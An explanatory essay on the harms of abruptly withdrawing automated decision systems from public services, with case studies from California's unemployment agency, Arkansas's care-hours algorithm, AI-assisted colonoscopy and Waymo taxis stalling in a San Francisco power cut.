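# The risks of abruptly withdrawing an automated system from a critical service

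## Automated systems in public services and the ways of withdrawing them

Governments use software to decide, or to help officials decide, who receives a benefit, whose claim needs checking and which case someone should open next. An automated system is software that makes or largely determines such decisions. Some apply fixed rules that programmers wrote, such as an income limit for a benefit. Others use machine learning, in which the software derives a scoring formula from records of past cases. The deployer is the body that uses the system in its service, usually an agency or a local council, and the supplier is the company that provides it.

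When an automated system in a public service turns out to be unlawful or dangerous, the deployer has to stop it. By then people may rely on the service that runs through it, and a badly handled stop can leave them without money, care or an answer. The damage depends partly on what the software was used for.

### What the systems do inside a service

An eligibility system compares the facts in an application, such as income and household size, with the conditions for a benefit, then approves or refuses the application or calculates an amount. Applicants can't be paid until the system has produced this result. In 2006 the US state of Indiana signed a ten-year contract with IBM and a call-centre company to automate applications for benefits that more than a million residents received, including food stamps and Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes). The governor cancelled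 the $1.3 billion contract in 2009 after complaints about long waits, lost documents and improper refusals (Redden, Brand and colleagues, *Automating Public Services*, 2022).

A fraud detection system compares records from different sources, or scores each claim for risk, and flags the claims that look suspicious. A flag can lead to further checks or straight to a penalty. At North Tyneside Council in England, the software gave each claim for housing or council tax benefit a risk rating, and a high rating meant more checks before payment. The council dropped the software in 2019 because it often rated low-risk claims as high-risk and gave no reason, which delayed payment to an unknown number of people. Flags led straight to penalties in Australia's Robodebt scheme, which sent out debt notices automatically, and at Michigan's unemployment agency, which made false findings of fraud.

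A triage system ranks cases by urgency or risk so that staff can handle the most serious first or examine some more closely. The UK Home Office had a tool that marked visa applications green, amber or red. Campaigners took the Home Office to court, arguing that the ranking discriminated by nationality. In August 2020, before the court had reviewed the case, the Home Office announced that it would stop using the tool. Any harm from a ranking comes from its effect on who waits and who faces harder questions, since the ranking itself does not refuse anyone.

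### Pause, rollback and decommissioning

Withdrawal means taking all or part of an automated system out of use, for any reason and for any length of time. Researchers have mostly used narrower terms. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) studied 40 campaigns against algorithms, 24 of them successful, and defined "abandonment" as an organisation's decision to stop developing or using an algorithm because of its harms. It distinguished this from repair, in which the owner keeps the system and corrects it. Epic, for example, repaired its sepsis prediction model, which is used in several hundred US hospitals, after outside researchers found flaws in it. The second version had different inputs and a different target. *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) also left out systems that their owners had stopped and later brought back. The wider term suits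 the question of harm better, since even a temporary withdrawal can cause a family to miss its rent.

A hypothetical office pays housing support to 20,000 households. Its software approves applications, cancels payments when it detects possible fraud, and ranks requests from people facing eviction. In March, the office's lawyers discover that many of the cancellations were unlawful.

The office could pause the cancellations until the lawyers had finished their review, while the software went on approving applications and ranking eviction cases. A pause is a withdrawal that the deployer intends to be temporary, and it often covers only one kind of decision. It can become permanent, as in Pittsburgh, where the mayor paused the city's predictive policing software in December 2019 and the city announced in June 2020 that it had ended the programme. Programmes that were stopped can also return.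 Malta stopped a video surveillance programme called "Safe City" and years later appointed a new board to oversee it, one of several such returns that Chappidi and Singh found.

The office could instead roll back, which means returning to an earlier version of the system or an earlier way of working. It might return to last year's software, which flagged suspicious claims and left the decision to an officer, or to the paper files it used before it had any software. A rollback will not work in practice if the experienced officers have left or the old version cannot read the new database.

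Decommissioning is permanent removal, and it includes what the deployer does with the system's data and records. The office would have to end its contract and close the accounts through which the supplier's staff can reach claimants' data. It would also have to store the fraud scores securely, because a household that appeals against a cancelled payment will need them as evidence. In *Decommission*, a part of its technical standard for AI, the Australian government applies the term to the entire production system, including any components that an agency shuts down or repurposes, and distinguishes it from retiring a single model or dataset. It warns of unauthorised access and data breaches. *Statement 40*, which covers the decommissioning plan, adds that agencies should tell employees, partners and users the schedule, the reasons and the expected impacts, and give them information about alternatives.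 This guidance is sensible for a planned removal, but the office in the example has no time to plan one while unlawful cancellations go out every night.

A pause, a rollback and a decommissioning can follow one another. The office might pause the cancellations in March, roll back to decisions by officers in April and decommission the fraud component the next year, while the part that approves applications keeps running throughout. HireVue, whose software screens job applicants, made a similar partial withdrawal when it removed facial analysis from its product and kept the rest.

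### What governments have stopped, and why

Redden and colleagues at the Data Justice Lab, a research group, looked for automated systems that governments had paused or cancelled. Between February and September 2020 they asked researchers and civil society organisations in several countries for examples, and searched news reports, government documents and institutional websites. They limited the search to Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, partly because the team could read the languages. They found 61 systems. For 12 of these, four each in fraud detection, child welfare and policing, they also collected legal documents, audits and press reports, and interviewed 23 people in all.

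Of the 61 systems, 33 were in North America, 10 in the United Kingdom, 11 in the rest of Europe, and 7 in Australia and New Zealand. Policing and law was by far the largest field, with 32 systems, 17 of which involved facial recognition. Welfare followed with 12, most of them for fraud detection. There were five systems in child protection, four in education and three in immigration. The remaining five were in finance, border control, health and a "smart city" project.

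The researchers also coded the reasons behind each decision. One system could have several, and the average was between two and three.

| Reason for pausing or cancelling | Systems (of 61) |
|---|---|
| Government doubts about effectiveness | 31 |
| Criticism or protest from civil society | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
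| Critical government review | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |
| Procurement or ownership problems | 6 |
| Other | 5 |
| Supplier stopped offering the system | 3 |

Doubts about effectiveness sometimes concerned basic accuracy. Sweden used a system to check whether people on one unemployment benefit were meeting their obligations, and to issue warnings or withhold payments if they were not. A 2018 review found that 10 to 15 per cent of its decisions were wrong, and the government switched it off. Nine of the 19 cases classed as "legal action" were city councils passing bans on facial recognition or predictive policing. Redden and colleagues counted ten legal challenges in the usual sense. Eight succeeded, one was still pending, and in one the government gave up the system before the court had reviewed it.

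Few governments publish a register of the automated systems they use, so nobody knows what share of all systems the 61 represent. A council that quietly let a contract lapse would probably not be counted. Redden and colleagues acknowledge that their list may be incomplete and warn that the influence of press coverage is hard to establish when several pressures act at once.

Few people can have come to rely on roughly half of the 61 systems, which limits what the list can show about harm from withdrawal. Governments stopped three systems during development and nine after a pilot, and in 18 cases they imposed a ban or moratorium that the researchers classed as pre-emptive. Governments withdrew the other 31 after putting them into use. Government reviews or legal challenges helped to end 18 of those, and critical press coverage played a part in 17. Deployers under this kind of pressure often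 do not choose when to stop.

The more recent count by Chappidi and Singh supports this. They searched a public database of 2,109 AI incidents and controversies, in business as well as government, and found 91 systems that their owners had abandoned. Of these, 77 (85 per cent) were already in use. Ethical concerns such as discrimination or surveillance contributed to 81 of the decisions, and a shortage of resources to only four. The high share of ethical concerns is unsurprising because the database collects controversies. When the same researchers surveyed practitioners, the respondents mentioned technical difficulties and cost much more often.

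### What the survey records about the aftermath

Redden and colleagues studied why governments cancel systems, and their material has less detail on what happened after cancellation. Some of the short entries describe what followed. In 2016, after teachers sued, Houston's school district ended its contract for software that rated teachers and did not replace it with other software. Spokane, in Washington state, spent nearly three years trying to make a tool for pretrial decisions work with state court data, then switched to a simpler one that needed less information. The Home Office said it would redesign its visa process. Each of the 12 longer case studies has a part on the system's impact and another on what might happen next.

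The survey's tables, however, do not cover waiting times after a withdrawal, the number of undecided cases that piled up, or the number of people who lost or regained a payment. The survey is therefore good evidence that governments withdraw automated systems fairly often and under outside pressure, but it cannot show how often a withdrawal hurt anyone. Later research has not filled this gap. Chappidi and Singh (2026) list the broader impacts of removing AI systems among the subjects for future work.

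### Two errors

A deployer can err by leaving a faulty system running. Between December 2012 and January 2015, Michigan's health department used software to match people on food assistance against outstanding arrest warrants for serious crimes. The software wrongly matched more than 19,000 residents, who automatically lost their food assistance. It took a class action to stop the practice. Johnson and colleagues found that withdrawals forced by courts or regulators often took years, much longer than voluntary ones. In Idaho, an algorithm cut people's home care, and their lawyers spent about 2,000 hours, plus more than $40,000 on experts, to reach a settlement.

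The other error is to remove the system in a way that does new harm. In the imagined housing office, households keep their money when the office switches off the part that cancels payments. But switching off the part that approves applications leaves new applicants with nothing until an officer picks up the file, which could take months if no officers are free. Something similar happened when US courts struck down algorithms that assessed people's eligibility for care. The rulings were sound, but the states had not prepared for them, and Johnson and colleagues report that officials scrambled to develop a new process, which could mean training human assessors.

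Harm from a running system is much easier to see than harm from its removal. A wrongful debt notice has a date, an amount and a recipient who can sue. A person whose application sits unread after a switch-off may never learn that the software was involved, and incident databases are designed mainly to record what systems do while they run. This imbalance could tempt a deployer to assume that nothing more needs to be done after the switch-off. An agency that wants to keep an unlawful system could also use the imbalance as an excuse, since it can always say that people depend on the system.

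Robodebt, Michigan's automated fraud findings and the Dutch tax authority's fraud register all had to end, as did most of the systems whose withdrawal later caused trouble. The open question is how to stop such systems without again harming the people they served.

Some withdrawals do users little harm. One British council that stopped using risk ratings for benefit claims told the researchers that the software had made no material difference and that the council was well within its processing times anyway. In August 2020, UK exam boards scrapped the grades that an algorithm had assigned to school-leavers, within days of publishing them, and issued grades based on teachers' assessments, which already existed for the same students. By contrast, the states that had to train new assessors relied on their software and had no substitute ready.

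## When a service depends on its automated system

Unlike the British council, the US states that had to train new assessors depended on their software. Dependence is how much worse a service would perform if its automated system stopped today, with the same staff and the same number of cases. The service's performance before the software arrived is a poor guide to this, since the people who did the work then may have retired.

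Judging how much a service depends on its automated system requires a measure, such as decisions per week or errors per hundred decisions, and a length of time. An office that loses its software for a morning may fall only a few files behind, but after a month thousands of people may be waiting for an answer. Dependence also varies between parts of one system. The imagined housing office depends heavily on the part that approves applications, but it needs the part that cancels payments only to catch real fraud.

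### Use, contracts and trust

A system can run all day without the service depending on it, as the British council's risk ratings did. A service can also depend on a system that rarely runs. A pensions office, for example, might run a program one night a year to recalculate every pension when the rates change. If the program failed that night, staff would have to do several hundred thousand calculations by hand.

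Contractual lock-in makes it expensive for a deployer to leave its supplier, for example because of exit fees or years left on the contract. This makes the deployer reluctant to stop using a system, though Indiana's governor cancelled a ten-year contract after three years. Dependence determines what happens to users if the deployer does stop. A locked-in office with plenty of trained officers could stop using its software tomorrow, keep paying the fees and serve claimants about as well as before, while an office that rents software by the month could be unable to serve them without it. Lock-in can turn into dependence if only the supplier can read the case records, and this may be true of many services that share a supplier.

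Staff may also trust a system too much and accept its wrong answers, which psychologists call automation bias. Unlike dependence, which causes harm when the system is off, automation bias causes harm while it is running. Thirty officers who carefully check every output cannot replace software that decides thousands of cases a week. Three hundred officers who accept every output unchecked could manage without the software, provided they still knew how to decide a case.

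### Why technologies become hard to remove

David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology policy, described a dilemma in 1980. While a technology is young, people can still control it, but they know too little about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, quote the passage and complain that researchers cite the dilemma much more than they engage with the rest of Collingridge's work, much of which concerned ways out of it. Collingridge recommended keeping several technical options open to avoid relying on a single technology, and choosing technologies whose performance suffers little from a mistake. He preferred many small units to a few very large ones, which tie their owners to specialised and expensive infrastructure.

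The dilemma only partly applies to automated systems. Governments stopped about half of the 61 systems in the Data Justice Lab's survey before many people could have come to rely on them, so early control is possible. Late control need not be disruptive either. Nobody could have counted Michigan's 19,000 wrong warrant matches before the software ran, but switching it off, even after two years, would only have let people keep their food assistance. Removing a system becomes disruptive when the service can no longer do the work without it.

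Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA, argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that a computer becomes indispensable once it is so enmeshed in a structure that it "can no longer be factored out without fatally impairing the whole structure", in a passage that Nicholas Carr quotes in Rough Type's *Eliza's world*. Weizenbaum admitted that this was "virtually a tautology", but it is useful because it directs attention to the connections around a computer instead of its abilities. A benefits office might buy a simple program to print letters, later let it assign case numbers, and then have the finance department pay by case number. Payments would now stop whenever the letter program did, although nobody at the office had decided that they should.

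In *Autonomous Technology* (1977), the political theorist Langdon Winner proposed a way to find out whether people have come to depend on a technology. They would disconnect crucial links in an organised system for a time and study what went wrong. Winner called this "epistemological Luddism" and distinguished it from smashing machines, because its purpose was to learn what a technology was doing for people or to them. In one version, groups would agree in advance to give up a technique and record their discomforts and newly felt needs. They could then decide whether to restore the old arrangement or build another. Winner expected "some variety of chaos and confusion" and thought it better to have this in the open. He also suggested, with some irony about his own proposals, that people should think less of a technology the more dependency it creates, because those who rely on systems they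 neither understand nor control are not free to change them.

Winner ruled out any act that would endanger life or safety. For a benefits office or a hospital, that excludes most of the experiment, since disrupting a payment system would leave people without money for rent. An office could still run a smaller version by giving its officers a sample of last month's applications, which the software has already decided and paid, and timing them as they decide the cases by hand. No applicant would have to wait, and the office would learn how many cases its staff can handle in a week. It would not discover connections of the kind Weizenbaum described, because the letter program would still be running.

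### Skill

An office's manual output depends on the size and skill of its staff. Managers can check staff numbers on the payroll, but lost skill is harder to notice because people who use software every day rarely do the work without it.

The most widely discussed measurement comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that installed AI software in November and December 2021 to mark suspected growths on the screen. Because the centres were taking part in a randomised trial, the software came on automatically on some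 days and stayed off on others, so the same doctors worked both with and without it.

The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the installation and the three months after it. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the installation, to give the doctors time to get used to the software. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience. The share of their examinations without AI that found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. After adjustment for the patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 per cent lower. The average number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed.

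When the software was on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of 734 examinations. By the counterfactual test, the centres' dependence in early 2022 was the difference between that rate and the 22.4 per cent found without the software, or about three points. The rate with the software was also lower than the 28.4 per cent the same doctors had achieved before they had any. Both differences could be chance, but if they are real, a service can come to depend on a tool that has not improved it.

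There are other possible explanations for the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from the waiting list. Examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* (2025), pointed out that busier, more tired doctors might find less. Osmani also doubted that people with 27 years of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, noted that Budzyń and colleagues did not report how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which can strongly affect detection. Detection rates fell most at the two centres where they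 had been highest, which the researchers accept could be regression to the mean.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter that shares its title with the study, offered a milder reading. When a tool reliably takes over part of a task, people practise that part less and turn their attention to other parts. The letter's authors regard this as unsafe only if the institution fails to preserve the abilities it will need when the tool is absent or wrong. They recommended regular practice with the AI off, and separate records of performance with and without it. In their published reply, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori described their own work as hypothesis-generating and called for rigorous trials.

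Mori also took part in a Norwegian trial that came closer to a real withdrawal. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after it was removed. The outcome was the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, the share was 28.3 per cent before AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent after its removal. For the seven less experienced doctors, it was 31.9, 39.5 and 36.3 per cent. Neither group's share after the removal differed significantly from its share before AI.

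This is more reassuring for the less experienced doctors than for the experienced ones, who had little reason to rely on the software because it had not measurably helped them. Even among the less experienced doctors, three performed only 14, 17 and 25 examinations in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues think timing may explain why the Polish results were different. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it, so a loss of skill may fade once the tool is gone. If that is right, staff are at their weakest on the day a system is switched off, and an average over the following months could hide the initial drop.

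A Japanese study also found no decline. In *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) followed detection with and without AI at one centre for three years and analysed 4,712 matched patients. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), welcomed the result but noted that the team included developers of the software. In their *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura and colleagues wrote that the studies of deskilling differ too much in length, population and method to allow a definite conclusion.

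A benefits agency can take only a limited lesson from this, because deciding a claim is a different skill from spotting a growth on a screen. It requires knowledge of rules and exceptions that officers build up slowly. At California's Employment Development Department (EDD), which pays unemployment benefits, staff who recalculate claims need three years of experience, schooling and formal testing to rise from the entry grade to Accountant I, and another three years for each grade after that. Richardson and Pahlka (2020), in *Recommendations to Set Path for Reform at the Employment Development Department*, concluded that new employees found it nearly impossible to perform essential tasks. An agency that has let its experienced staff go cannot replace them in the week its software stops.

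### Staff numbers and the backlog

The effect of too few staff is easier to calculate. If an office can decide fewer cases by hand than it receives, the rest pile up in a backlog of undecided cases:

backlog = (arrivals − manual capacity) × duration of the stop

Once the system is back, only the capacity left over after new arrivals can reduce the backlog:

clearing time = backlog ÷ (restored capacity − arrivals)

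Stopping an automated system can disrupt a service long after the system is running again. Suppose an office receives 8,000 applications a week and can decide only 3,000 by hand. If it stops its software for four weeks, the backlog grows by 5,000 a week and reaches 20,000. With the software running again, the office can decide 9,000 applications a week, but 8,000 new ones still arrive, so the backlog shrinks by only 1,000 a week. Clearing it takes 20 weeks, which brings the total disruption to 24 weeks.

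| Change to the example | Backlog at restart | Weeks to clear it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20,000 | 20 |
| Stop lasts two weeks | 10,000 | 10 |
| Manual capacity of 5,000 | 12,000 | 12 |
| Restored capacity of 10,000 | 20,000 | 10 |
| Restored capacity of 8,500 | 20,000 | 40 |
| Restored capacity of 8,000 | 20,000 | never |

Spare capacity after the restart is very important for clearing the backlog, but deployers could easily overlook it because a system that just keeps up with demand looks efficient. In the original example, each week of stoppage takes five weeks to catch up on. An office with no spare capacity would carry the backlog until demand fell or it hired more people.

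The order in which the office takes the cases affects how long each person waits, but not the size of the backlog. If the office always decides the oldest application first, nobody in the example waits longer than two and a half weeks. If it uses the software to decide each new application as it arrives, and works on the old ones only with the spare capacity, the last person in the backlog waits at least 20 weeks.

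These formulas hold only if arrivals stay constant, every case takes the same effort and the office starts with no backlog. None of these conditions is likely in practice. Delay can create more work. Richardson and Pahlka found that Californians who could not learn whether anyone was working on their applications filed multiple requests. Officers who are out of practice also decide fewer cases. If those in the example decided a fifth fewer, the backlog would grow to 22,400. Hiring may not help quickly. At EDD, training new employees took up almost all of the experienced employees' time. A stop can also add a large batch of cases at once, as with the 640,000 claims that Michigan stopped in 2020.

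### California's two-week closure

EDD's difficulties in 2020 allow a rough test of the arithmetic. In the week ending 22 August, it received an average of 60,368 new online claims a day. Its software handled about 60 per cent without help and sent the other 40 per cent, or 24,147 a day, to staff, who had dealt with 2,312 a day before the pandemic. Richardson and Pahlka, who led a team the governor had set up, found that the software was sending staff a disproportionate number of claims for fraud checks over simple matters such as the length of a name or an added middle initial.

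EDD (2020) told the governor in a letter that, by 16 September, 591,016 initial claims had been waiting for more than 21 days. It estimated that more than a million other people had received at least one payment and then stopped receiving money because of a later problem with their claim. Most of the agency's automation was working at the time. Richardson and Pahlka thought the agency could handle about 3,500 manual claims a day, and some 60,000 claims were arriving every day, so stopping the software completely would have been far worse.

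They recommended that EDD stop accepting new claims for two weeks while it installed identity-checking software from ID.me, which they expected to cut manual claims to about 3,500 a day. On 19 September EDD began sending new online applicants to a temporary page, where they left their contact details, and said it would invite them back on 5 October. People with existing claims could still certify for payments. EDD moved its most experienced staff from phone lines and training to the oldest and most complex claims, and assigned some newer staff to process mail and call claimants.

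When an office switches off its software, work keeps arriving but the office can process less of it. California instead held back incoming claims and kept its capacity. Suppose the backlog had been growing by about 10,000 claims a day, meaning staff were clearing some 14,000 of the 24,147 that arrived daily. Two more weeks at that rate would have added 140,000 claims. With only 3,500 arriving each day, the same staff could reduce the backlog by about 10,500 a day and clear the 591,016 initial claims in eight weeks. If they also had to resolve a million interrupted claims at the same rate, they would need about 22 weeks.

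EDD's forecast fell between these results. It expected to clear the backlog by 27 January 2021, almost 19 weeks after the closure began, and said that without changes it would still be working on the same claims well into July. The agreement is encouraging, but it is limited evidence because EDD based its plan on a model from Richardson and Pahlka's team and made the forecast before the closure started.

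The closure kept new claims out. California's Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises the state legislature, noted in October 2020 that EDD had reported few new applications for the week ending 3 October, while experienced staff went on processing existing claims. It is unclear whether they processed more than before, because EDD reported the same figure for both weeks, 226,176 regular claims, and the Legislative Analyst's Office suspected that the second was a placeholder. The closure's effect is also harder to isolate because, in the same period, the state had stopped automatically approving backdated claims under a programme for self-employed people, to limit possible fraud. Newly processed claims in that programme fell by more than 80 per cent in four weeks. Some of the August volume may therefore have been fraudulent, and would have fallen even if EDD had stayed open.

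EDD had only postponed those two weeks of claims until October, and the people who would have filed them still needed decisions. The new identity check, ID.me, could reduce the work. At August's rates, two weeks of claims would have sent about 340,000 cases to staff under the old process, compared with about 50,000 if ID.me performed as Richardson and Pahlka expected. If EDD had reopened with its old checks, the postponed claims would have arrived on top of October's own, and staff would have gained only two weeks to work on the older cases.

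EDD (2020) publicly promised to backdate the new claims as if people had applied during the closure, so that those eligible would receive their first payment within 21 days. Richardson and Pahlka argued that nobody would be paid later, because EDD normally took two weeks to make a first payment anyway. That could be true for applicants who answered the invitation promptly and passed the new identity check. Anyone who missed the email, or whom ID.me could not verify, would have had to wait longer.

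## What happens to people while the system is off

EDD planned to backdate the claims of people it turned away during its two-week closure. Without such an arrangement, people get the default outcome, which is whatever happens to their case if the system is off and nobody acts.

What happens to people while the system is off depends mainly on what the system does. If the imagined housing office stops cancelling payments, households continue to be paid, but if it stops approving applications, new applicants get nothing because payments cannot begin without approval.

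An automated screening system lets most cases pass and holds back the ones that look wrong. When it is off, everything goes through, including fraudulent claims. Michigan's unemployment agency took this risk when it removed fraud filters in 2020.

Stopping a ranking tool changes only the order of the queue, but the order can decide whether help arrives in time. Suppose the housing office has 100 requests from people facing eviction, ten of them urgent, and can deal with ten requests a day. Software that ranked the requests perfectly would let officers handle all the urgent ones on the first day. If the urgent requests are spread evenly through the pile and officers take requests in order of arrival, they will reach one urgent household a day. The average wait across all requests is the same either way. But if the urgent households will lose their homes after the fifth day, officers will reach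 only five of the ten in time without the ranking.

| What the system does | Default outcome when it stops | Who is likely to bear the cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cancels or reduces help | People keep what they have | Taxpayers, where someone was not entitled |
| Grants help | Applicants go without | New applicants |
| Screens cases | Every case goes through | The service, and victims of any fraud |
| Ranks cases | Staff take cases in another order | Urgent cases near the back |

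The rules around the software can reverse these outcomes. Some offices pay a claim unless the screening software flags it, but others pay only after the software clears it, so nobody at those offices gets paid while it is off. Similarly, if a benefit lapses after twelve months unless the office renews it, stopping the renewal software ends people's benefits one by one as their renewal dates arrive. A deployer therefore has to follow an actual case through the process to learn its default outcome.

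### Safe when off, or needed all the time

Safety engineers have long distinguished machines that are safe when they stop from machines that have to keep working. Air pressure holds a train's brakes off, so a leak applies them and the train stops. Engineers call this design fail-safe. An aircraft can't stop in flight, so its designers duplicate the flight controls and let a second set take over if one fails. They call this design fail-operational.

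Stopping software that cancels payments doesn't harm the households that receive them, but if software that approves applications stops, somebody else has to do its job. This distinction is useful but easy to misapply, because a system that is safe to stop in ordinary conditions can be dangerous to stop in an emergency.

A driverless taxi may not be fail-safe even though it can stop when it does not know what to do. On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 30 per cent of San Francisco and put out many of its traffic lights. Waymo's driverless taxis there treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but a car sometimes requests confirmation from a remote employee that its plan is safe. Waymo said that its cars had successfully handled 7,000 dark signals (Bloomberg Government, *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure*,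 2025), but that the requests for confirmation had overwhelmed its ability to respond (Smart Cities Dive, 2025).

The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (2026) reported that more than 1,500 taxis stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes, though this figure may count some cars more than once. People had to retrieve vehicles by hand at least 63 times. At least three taxis obstructed emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had caused the power cut. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised but declined to tell the city how many remote staff it had for each car or how long its cars had obstructed traffic, so the total disruption is unknown.

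A single car stopped on a quiet street does little harm, but hundreds stopped in traffic lanes when fire engines need the road can endanger people who never chose to ride in one. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) pointed to the worse possibility of an earthquake, flood or fire. The power cut that left the cars needing help also overwhelmed the remote staff who served as the fallback, because they could handle occasional requests but not requests from a large part of the fleet at once.

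Waymo eventually told its cars to pull over, park and return to their depots in waves. This was a better way to stop, and it required the driving software to be working. Office software can also need an orderly stop. If a benefits agency switches off its payment program halfway through a nightly run, staff may not know who has been paid. Letting the run finish first at least avoids that uncertainty.

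### Arkansas loses the algorithm that set care hours

ARChoices, a Medicaid programme in Arkansas, pays for carers to help disabled and frail elderly people at home with tasks such as bathing, dressing and meals. Its members are disabled enough to qualify for a nursing home and may have to move into one if they cannot get a carer. About 8,800 people belonged to the programme in 2018.

Until the end of 2015, nurses at the state's Department of Human Services used their own judgement to set each person's hours of care. In January 2016 the department merged two older programmes into ARChoices and began setting hours with an algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups, which sorted people into groups by their diagnoses and their answers to questions about their needs. Most people were then limited to fewer than 40 hours a week, whereas nurses had been able to award up to 48 in one of the old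 programmes and 56 in the other.

Almost half of the recipients had their services reduced, according to the federal appeals court's decision in *Elder v. Gillespie* (8th Cir. 2022). Seven recipients sued in January 2017, alleging that the change had cut their hours by 43 per cent on average (*Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, Arkansas Supreme Court, 2017).

Wendell Griffen, the county judge who heard the case, first issued a narrow order in February 2017 that barred the department from reassessing the seven plaintiffs with the algorithm and reducing their hours. The default outcome was good for them, because they already had carers and the order stopped only the cuts. The department continued to assess other people as before.

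On 14 May 2018 Griffen issued a much wider order, which barred the Arkansas Department of Human Services from using the algorithm for anyone until it had properly adopted the rule that authorised it. The department says on its website that the court found its public notice had not described the nature and significance of the change in method. Because the ruling was about procedure, not whether the formula gave people enough care, the department could lawfully bring back the same formula once it had followed the right steps.

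Within four days the department had persuaded a committee of legislators to approve an emergency rule containing the same assessment method, and had filed the rule. On 23 May Griffen suspended that rule as well, held the department in contempt and called the situation "a manufactured emergency". In his dissent in *Ark. Dep't of Human Servs. v. Ledgerwood*, Kemp (2019), the state's chief justice, described what officials had said at the hearing. The director who signed the justification for the emergency rule could not identify any facts showing an imminent danger, and testified that the agency would not lose federal funding for people already in the programme. Another official did not know of any request to the federal government to use a different assessment method. The majority nevertheless reversed the contempt finding, because the emergency procedure was a proper way to adopt a rule and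 Griffen's order had not ruled it out.

#### Nurses without permission

The department said that without the algorithm it could neither admit new people nor carry out the annual reassessments. Its nurses had set the hours until less than three years earlier, but on 12 June an official at the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, the federal agency that oversees Medicaid, told the state in an email that nurses could not use their discretion to award hours. The federal government had approved the programme on the basis of the algorithm and had approved no alternative.

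Kevin De Liban of Legal Aid of Arkansas, who represented the plaintiffs, disputed this. According to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, he argued that federal regulations do not require an algorithm and that the state's question to the federal agency had been "very short and slanted". If the email was right, Arkansas had the staff for a rollback but no longer had the legal authority, because approval for the old programmes had expired when ARChoices replaced them. If De Liban was right, the department had a fallback and did not use it. In either case, the state should have asked during the sixteen months between the lawsuit and the ruling, because an answer in 2017 would have given it time to get another method approved.

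#### The people who waited

By 11 June the department had 870 unprocessed applications and 1,360 people due for an annual reassessment. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported that by the end of August, 1,869 people had no award of hours and 2,411 were overdue for a reassessment. Reviewing each of 8,800 people once a year requires about 169 reviews a week. If no reviews were overdue when the order began, about 155 a week were not being done, so reassessments had almost completely stopped.

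People already in the programme had an existing award of hours, while new applicants had none. A missed review may have been welcome to someone whose hours the algorithm would have cut. But existing recipients were still in an uncertain position, because in June the department was waiting for federal officials to say whether it could continue to serve people with overdue reviews.

Mark White, a deputy director of the responsible division, told legislators in September that in "several instances" people waiting for care hours had ended up in institutions. White was asking the legislators to restore the algorithm and so had a reason to stress the harm. But Luke Mattingly, who ran a non-profit care provider and agreed with critics that the algorithm's cuts were wrong, told the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette that the freeze was keeping elderly people from the help they needed to stay out of nursing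 homes. He said even 30 hours of care would greatly help someone who had none.

The algorithm had done similar harm while it was running. De Liban knew of two people who had gone into institutions because their care was reduced. Legal Aid had received no complaints about hours before 2016, but had heard from about 175 people since. Appeals seldom helped, and one legislator had seen figures showing that nine of 281 succeeded over two years. These counts are too rough to show whether running the algorithm or removing it did more harm, but they do show that running it mainly hurt people who already had care, while removing it mainly hurt people who were trying to get it.

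Under an order combining the two, the department could have spared both groups by keeping the existing hours of everyone in the programme and giving each new applicant a provisional award, with a promise that the later decision could only raise it. The federal government normally covered about 70 per cent of the programme's cost, but it had approved only the algorithm, so it might not have paid for those awards.

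#### What came afterwards

The first replacement was the same algorithm that the plaintiffs had gone to court to stop. In September 2018 a legislative panel approved a new rule for it, a few days after two health committees had recommended against this. The county court then lifted its ban, according to the Arkansas Supreme Court's *Dept. of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019). The state could then use the algorithm again, after about four months without a working method.

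In January 2019 the department switched to a different algorithm. Nurses from a private company, Optum, visited people and asked them a set of questions, and software used the answers to assign each person to a tier. Arkansas Business' *As Medicaid Denials Surge, Some Question Optum Assessments* (2019) reported that the department refused services to 17 per cent of 2,431 existing members and 33 per cent of 1,207 new applicants, about 810 people in all. The department later found that nearly 150 people it had refused were eligible.

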